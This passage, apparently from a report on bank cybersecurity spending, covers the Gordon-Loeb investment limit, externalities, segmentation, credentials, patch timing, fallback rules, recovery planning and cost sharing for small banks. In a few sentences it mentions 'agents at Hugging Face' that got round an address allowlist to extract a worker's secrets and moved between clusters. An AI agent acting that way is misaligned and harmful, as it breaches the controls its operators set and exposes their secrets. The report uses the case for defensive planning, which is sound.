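Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds for every formula that meets their assumptions. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, mathematicians later proved that it holds for a wide range of these formulas. But in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson built an example that meets all the original assumptions and justifies spending up to 50%. When he relaxed one technical condition on how smoothly the risk falls, the justified spending came arbitrarily close to 100%.

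His examples rely on spending that almost eliminates a threat. Suppose every $6 the bank spends removes about $10 of expected loss, and $600,000 removes nearly all of it. The bank should then spend almost $600,000, which is nearly 60% of the original expected loss. Some real controls are similar. Shutting down a connector, for example, closes that route completely.

The limit can also fail when a control has a large fixed cost, because spending half as much doesn't give half the protection. Gordon and Loeb assumed no new fixed costs. They also simplified in ways that matter to banks, by modelling a firm that faces one threat in one period and cares only about average losses. If a $20 million theft would bankrupt a bank, the bank might reasonably spend more than its average losses would justify, as people do when they buy insurance. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity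 investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to attacks that arrive in clusters.

The model also treats the chance of an attack as fixed, although attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains. The defender's best level of spending can then jump from nothing to "all in", and may be as high as the whole potential loss. Suppose a thief expects $2 million from the loan files and an attack costs $1.5 million. A defence removes the reason to attack only if it adds more than $500,000 to the thief's costs.

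The 37% limit is therefore most useful as a warning. If a supplier proposes a control that costs 80% of the expected loss, the bank should ask for evidence that the control would remove nearly all of that loss.

### When others bear the loss

A bank's own calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. Suppose the theft also costs borrowers and other banks $25 million that the example bank doesn't have to pay. The total expected loss is then $2.25 million a year. Under the formula in which spending $250,000 halves the risk, the best amount to spend for everyone together is $500,000, twice what is best for the bank alone. Doubling its spending would save the others about $208,000 a year but leave the bank $83,000 worse off, so a bank that considers only its own costs won't do it.

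Adrian and colleagues argue that this kind of gap makes public intervention necessary. But the gap can also mean that firms spend too much rather than too little. If an attacker picks the weakest of several similar banks, part of what each bank spends only diverts the attacker to another, so all of them may spend more than is useful. However, a bank that finds and reports a flaw in shared software protects every other user of it.

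### What the main controls do

Adrian and colleagues recommend segmentation, strict access controls and "zero-trust" designs, in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the network. They acknowledge that these controls can be costly and difficult, and they don't measure how much any of them reduces losses. Most of the evidence comes from reconstructing incidents and asking which barrier would have blocked the intruder's route. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because a blocked intruder can try another route. When a list of permitted addresses blocked the agents at Hugging Face, they found another way to extract the worker's secrets.

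A strong login requires more than a password. A code from a phone helps, but an attacker can use a fake login page to capture the code and pass it to the real site within seconds. A hardware security key checks the site's address before it responds, so a fake page gets nothing usable. Even an ordinary login would have kept strangers from running programs on the open Ray clusters.

Programs also need credentials, and the bank can limit how long these last and what they give access to. An expiry date would have disabled the LiteLLM key that someone exposed in May and an attacker used in October. Narrower permissions would have kept the thieves in the Drift attack away from old support cases. But the service that issues short-lived credentials becomes a target, and if it fails, every program that depends on it soon stops working.

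Network segmentation divides a firm's network into zones and blocks traffic between them unless a rule allows it. The fraud model's zone needs to receive payments and read the customer history and model files. It does not need to contact the loan files, staff laptops or the controls of the backup system. An intruder in the fraud model's container could then try to reach other systems only through the few permitted connections. Segmentation and separate administrator accounts for each zone would probably have slowed the agents at Hugging Face as they moved from one cluster to others.

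Most of the cost comes from finding out which connections the bank's programs need. If staff overlook a connection used by, say, the monthly job that retrains the fraud model, the new rules will break that job. The bank can first run the rules through at least one month-end in a mode that only records what they would block. It can also start with the few zones where a break-in would do the most harm.

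Limits on outbound traffic apply the same idea to connections leaving the bank. On a gateway, they would have stopped the malware in both false LiteLLM releases from sending out the keys it collected.

Logs help only if an intruder can't erase them and someone reads them. The bank should immediately copy them to a separate system that accepts new records but doesn't let ordinary administrators change old ones. It can keep the full text of questions and loan passages in a smaller store with stricter access, because most people diagnosing faults need only times, accounts and error messages.

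*CyberAId* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys in which most breaches followed alerts that nobody had investigated, and about two thirds of security teams couldn't keep up with their alerts. The researchers are developing a platform for this problem, so they have an interest in citing these findings. A system that raises thousands of alerts a day will also have raised some before almost any breach. But a prompt response to the alert at Hugging Face could probably have stopped the agents on the first day, so a bank may gain more from keeping staff on call at weekends than from collecting more data.

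An automatic response is faster, but a false alarm can cause an outage. The bank could let software shut off the loan assistant at the first serious sign of an intruder. For the fraud model, the same alarm should switch payment checks to simpler rules and alert a person.

Stronger isolation is justified mainly where other firms' programs run alongside the bank's most sensitive work. Separate virtual machines would have made it harder for the researchers who exploited the Nvidia toolkit flaw at Replicate to reach other customers' prompts. Handling a merger team's documents might justify a separate machine, but running a chatbot that answers questions about the staff handbook doesn't.

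### How fast to patch

Installing fixes quickly would have closed Ollama's memory leak ten weeks before Cyera announced it. But an untested fix can cause an outage, so how quickly to install a fix should depend on who can reach the flaw.

Suppose an update to the fraud model's server has a 2% chance of stopping the model for a day, which would cost the bank $140,000. Three days of testing would catch the problem, so skipping the tests has an expected cost of $2,800. If attackers have a 1% chance each day of using the flaw that the update fixes to do $5 million of damage, waiting three days has an expected cost of about $150,000, and the bank should install the update at once. If only two internal programs can connect to the server and the daily chance is 0.01%, the expected cost of waiting falls to about $1,500, and the bank should test first.

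A staged installation avoids much of this conflict. The bank updates one server, sends it copies of live payments, and compares its scores with those from a server that still runs the old version. The scores should match, because the model hasn't changed. At a bank that handles a million payments a day, an hour of payments gives about 40,000 comparisons. If the scores match, the bank updates the remaining servers in groups and keeps the old version ready in case it has to switch back. The loan assistant is harder to compare because its wording is partly random, but staff can check its answers to a fixed set of questions.

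The ESRB warns that assessing each flaw individually will create a bottleneck when serious flaws arrive in large numbers. A bank can decide most cases in advance. Its policy might be to block access within hours to any flawed system that outsiders can attack, then install the fix in stages the same day. Flaws that only a few internal programs can reach could wait for a week of testing, and the rest could wait for a monthly update. The bank should still review the minor flaws together, since an attacker may be able to combine them.

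If attackers are already using a flaw and no tested fix is ready, the bank needs a way to work without the system, at least for a day.

### Working without the model

Every important model needs a fallback, which can be much simpler than the model. For the fraud model, a few fixed rules could limit foreign payments at night and block merchants with recent fraud. In the earlier example, such rules cut the extra loss on a day without the model from $140,000 to $60,000. If the bank expects two such days a year, the rules should save it $160,000 annually.

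The rules must not depend on whatever has failed, so they should run on a separate server with their own credentials and a local copy of the few facts they need. They also become less effective as fraudsters change their methods. The bank can check how well they would work by running them silently beside the model every day and comparing what the rules and the model would each have blocked.

If the loan assistant is unavailable, staff will have to read the agreements themselves. If it normally answers 300 questions a day and each takes 20 minutes by hand, that is 100 hours of work, a full day for more than twelve people. The bank probably can't spare them, so it should decide beforehand which questions can't wait. Staff also need a way to open the documents if the document store is down.

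Suspected tampering is harder to handle than an outage. Suppose the bank thinks someone has altered the fraud model, which now stops 65% of fraud instead of 70%. Switching to rules that stop 40% would let through another $50,000 of fraud a day. The suspect model still stops more fraud on average, but the intruder may be waiting to send through one very large payment. The bank could keep the model for small payments and send large ones to the rules and to human reviewers while it investigates.

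Staff need to follow the right order to switch a system off safely. For the fraud model, they would switch payment screening to the rules, disconnect the server from the network, save a copy of its memory and disks for investigators, and then cancel its credentials. Switching off the power first would destroy evidence that exists only in memory, and cancelling the credentials first might cause payments already in progress to fail.

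To restart it, they would build a new server from files with known hashes, issue new credentials, and check the model's scores on old payments before sending it a small share of live ones. The latest backup may not be safe. If the intruder altered the model three weeks ago and the bank keeps backups for only two weeks, every copy contains the change. The bank should keep some older copies where the system's ordinary administrators can't alter them.

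Rehearsing a recovery can reveal dependencies missing from the written plan. For example, the servers may need passwords from a vault before they can start, while the vault runs on one of those servers. The bank should also time the rehearsal, because a three-day recovery is of little use for a system the bank can do without for only four hours.

### Recovering from bare metal

An intruder with administrator access might disable all of a bank's systems at once. An ordinary backup site may not help, because it usually copies changes, including damage, from the main site within seconds and often accepts the same administrator accounts. UK supervisors have raised with the largest banks the idea of independent recovery systems, which could take over if a bank's primary operating systems were compromised. Khaleej Times calls this "bare metal" recovery, a term that usually means rebuilding a system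 on an empty machine.

Such a system needs its own machines, network and administrator accounts, along with clean copies of critical data. Sukand Ramachandran of the consultancy BCG told Reuters that without separate, secure copies, an attack could lock customers out of their accounts and disrupt payments across the economy. The copies also have to be recent. If the last clean one is six hours old, the bank must re-enter six hours of transactions from other records, such as those of the payment networks.

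The main objection to an independent system is cost. Suppose a global bank has a 1% chance each year of losing all its main systems. Recovery would take ten days without an independent system and two days with one, and each day costs the bank $150 million. The independent system then saves the bank an average of $12 million a year. If it costs $30 million a year to maintain, the bank loses money by building it. But if each day also costs customers and other firms $300 million, the total saving averages $36 million a year, and the system is worth building.

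A bank that did this calculation might decide not to build such a system unless it was required to. But the Gordon-Loeb model excludes catastrophes, so it doesn't apply to a loss this large. Even without a requirement, a bank that might not survive ten days without its systems has a reason to pay more than $12 million.

The bank can reduce the cost by limiting the independent system to a few services, such as payments and account balances. That system could screen payments with fixed rules on ordinary processors instead of models on GPUs. It would not prevent theft, and it would give thieves another copy of the data to look for. The same attack could also disable it if it ran the same flawed software, so the bank may need different products in the few places where outsiders can connect.

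### Three firms, three answers

The table applies the four steps to three invented firms.

| | Community bank | Mid-sized bank | Global bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | A customer chatbot from its core provider | The loan assistant, and a fraud model on rented GPUs | Fraud models in its own data centres |
| Most serious harm | Disclosure of account data | Disclosure of loan files; altered or missing fraud scores | Altered scores or an outage across many millions of payments |
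| Likeliest route in | A stolen staff password, or a break-in at the provider | A stolen credential or a tampered package | A stolen administrator account or a tampered component |
| Adopt first | Strong login for the chatbot's settings; no access to data it doesn't need; a staffed phone line | Narrow, short-lived credentials; limits on outbound traffic; segmentation; backup fraud rules | Separate administrators for each zone; staged patching; hash checks on models and servers; staff on call at all hours; independent recovery for payments |
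| Defer | Its own gateway, monitoring team and second provider | Confidential computing; a second provider for the loan assistant; bare-metal recovery for the whole bank | Confidential computing for most models; independent copies of systems it can do without |
| Risk that remains | A break-in at the provider that exposes many banks at once | A breach at the model provider; a small change to the scores that nobody notices | A dishonest administrator; a flaw in software that the main and recovery systems share |

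Only inexpensive defences are proportionate for the community bank, mostly because it has little at stake. If the chatbot has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $500,000 loss, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, and 37% of that is $3,700. This would pay for a few security keys and a day or two of staff time. Removing the chatbot's access to account balances might cost nothing, and would leave little to steal for a thief who took over the chatbot.

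The mid-sized bank's greatest dangers come from credentials and code it controls, so it can reduce them cheaply itself. It rents a virtual machine with its own GPU, which already limits what other tenants can do to the fraud model. The global bank has no outside tenants on its machines, so confidential computing would protect it mainly from its own administrators. But its large payment volume justifies round-the-clock staff, since even a brief delay in noticing an attack could be expensive.

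Each bank should also write down what would make it reconsider a deferred control. For example, if the community bank's provider lets the chatbot make payments, the bank's $10,000 estimate no longer applies. The mid-sized bank should reconsider isolation if its GPU company starts dividing one GPU among several customers.

### What small firms can buy or share

Most banks in the United States are small. The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) counts 961 banks under its supervision, of which 695 have less than $1 billion in assets. Under US safety standards, a bank's controls should suit its size and activities, but some defences have a minimum price. Gordon and Loeb note that if a control's fixed cost is high enough, a firm's best choice is to buy nothing.

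A defence that is too expensive for one bank can be worthwhile if enough banks share it. Suppose a monitoring service costs $200,000 a year however many banks use it, and prevents $8,000 of expected losses a year at each. It breaks even when 25 banks split the cost. If 50 banks split it, each pays $4,000 to prevent $8,000 of expected losses. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry initiatives to the defensive use of advanced AI, so that firms can respond together.

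Fatouros and colleagues propose a platform for banks to share detection rules and descriptions of suspicious behaviour without exchanging customer data. A small bank could then recognise an attack that a larger one had already seen. The researchers haven't yet tested the platform in practice. Such a platform would also need its own protection, because someone who planted a false rule could stop many banks from detecting the same attack.

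A small bank has to rely on its contract for anything inside the provider's systems. It should ask for prompt notice of any break-in that touches its data, including one that causes no outage. The contract should also limit how long the provider keeps conversations, require a warning before the provider changes the underlying model, and let the bank retrieve its data in a usable form. A bank that can't negotiate these terms alone may get better terms through a group of the provider's customers.

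A contract can't retrieve stolen data, and it may not cover the loss. If the contract limits the provider's liability to a year's fees of $50,000, the bank bears the other $450,000 of a $500,000 loss. Even without such a limit, a provider that owed $500,000 to each of 400 banks would face $200 million in claims at once, and might not be able to pay.

A provider or shared service cannot take over all of a bank's duties. Someone at the bank still has to remove former employees' accounts, check what its chatbot can access, and answer when the provider calls about a break-in.
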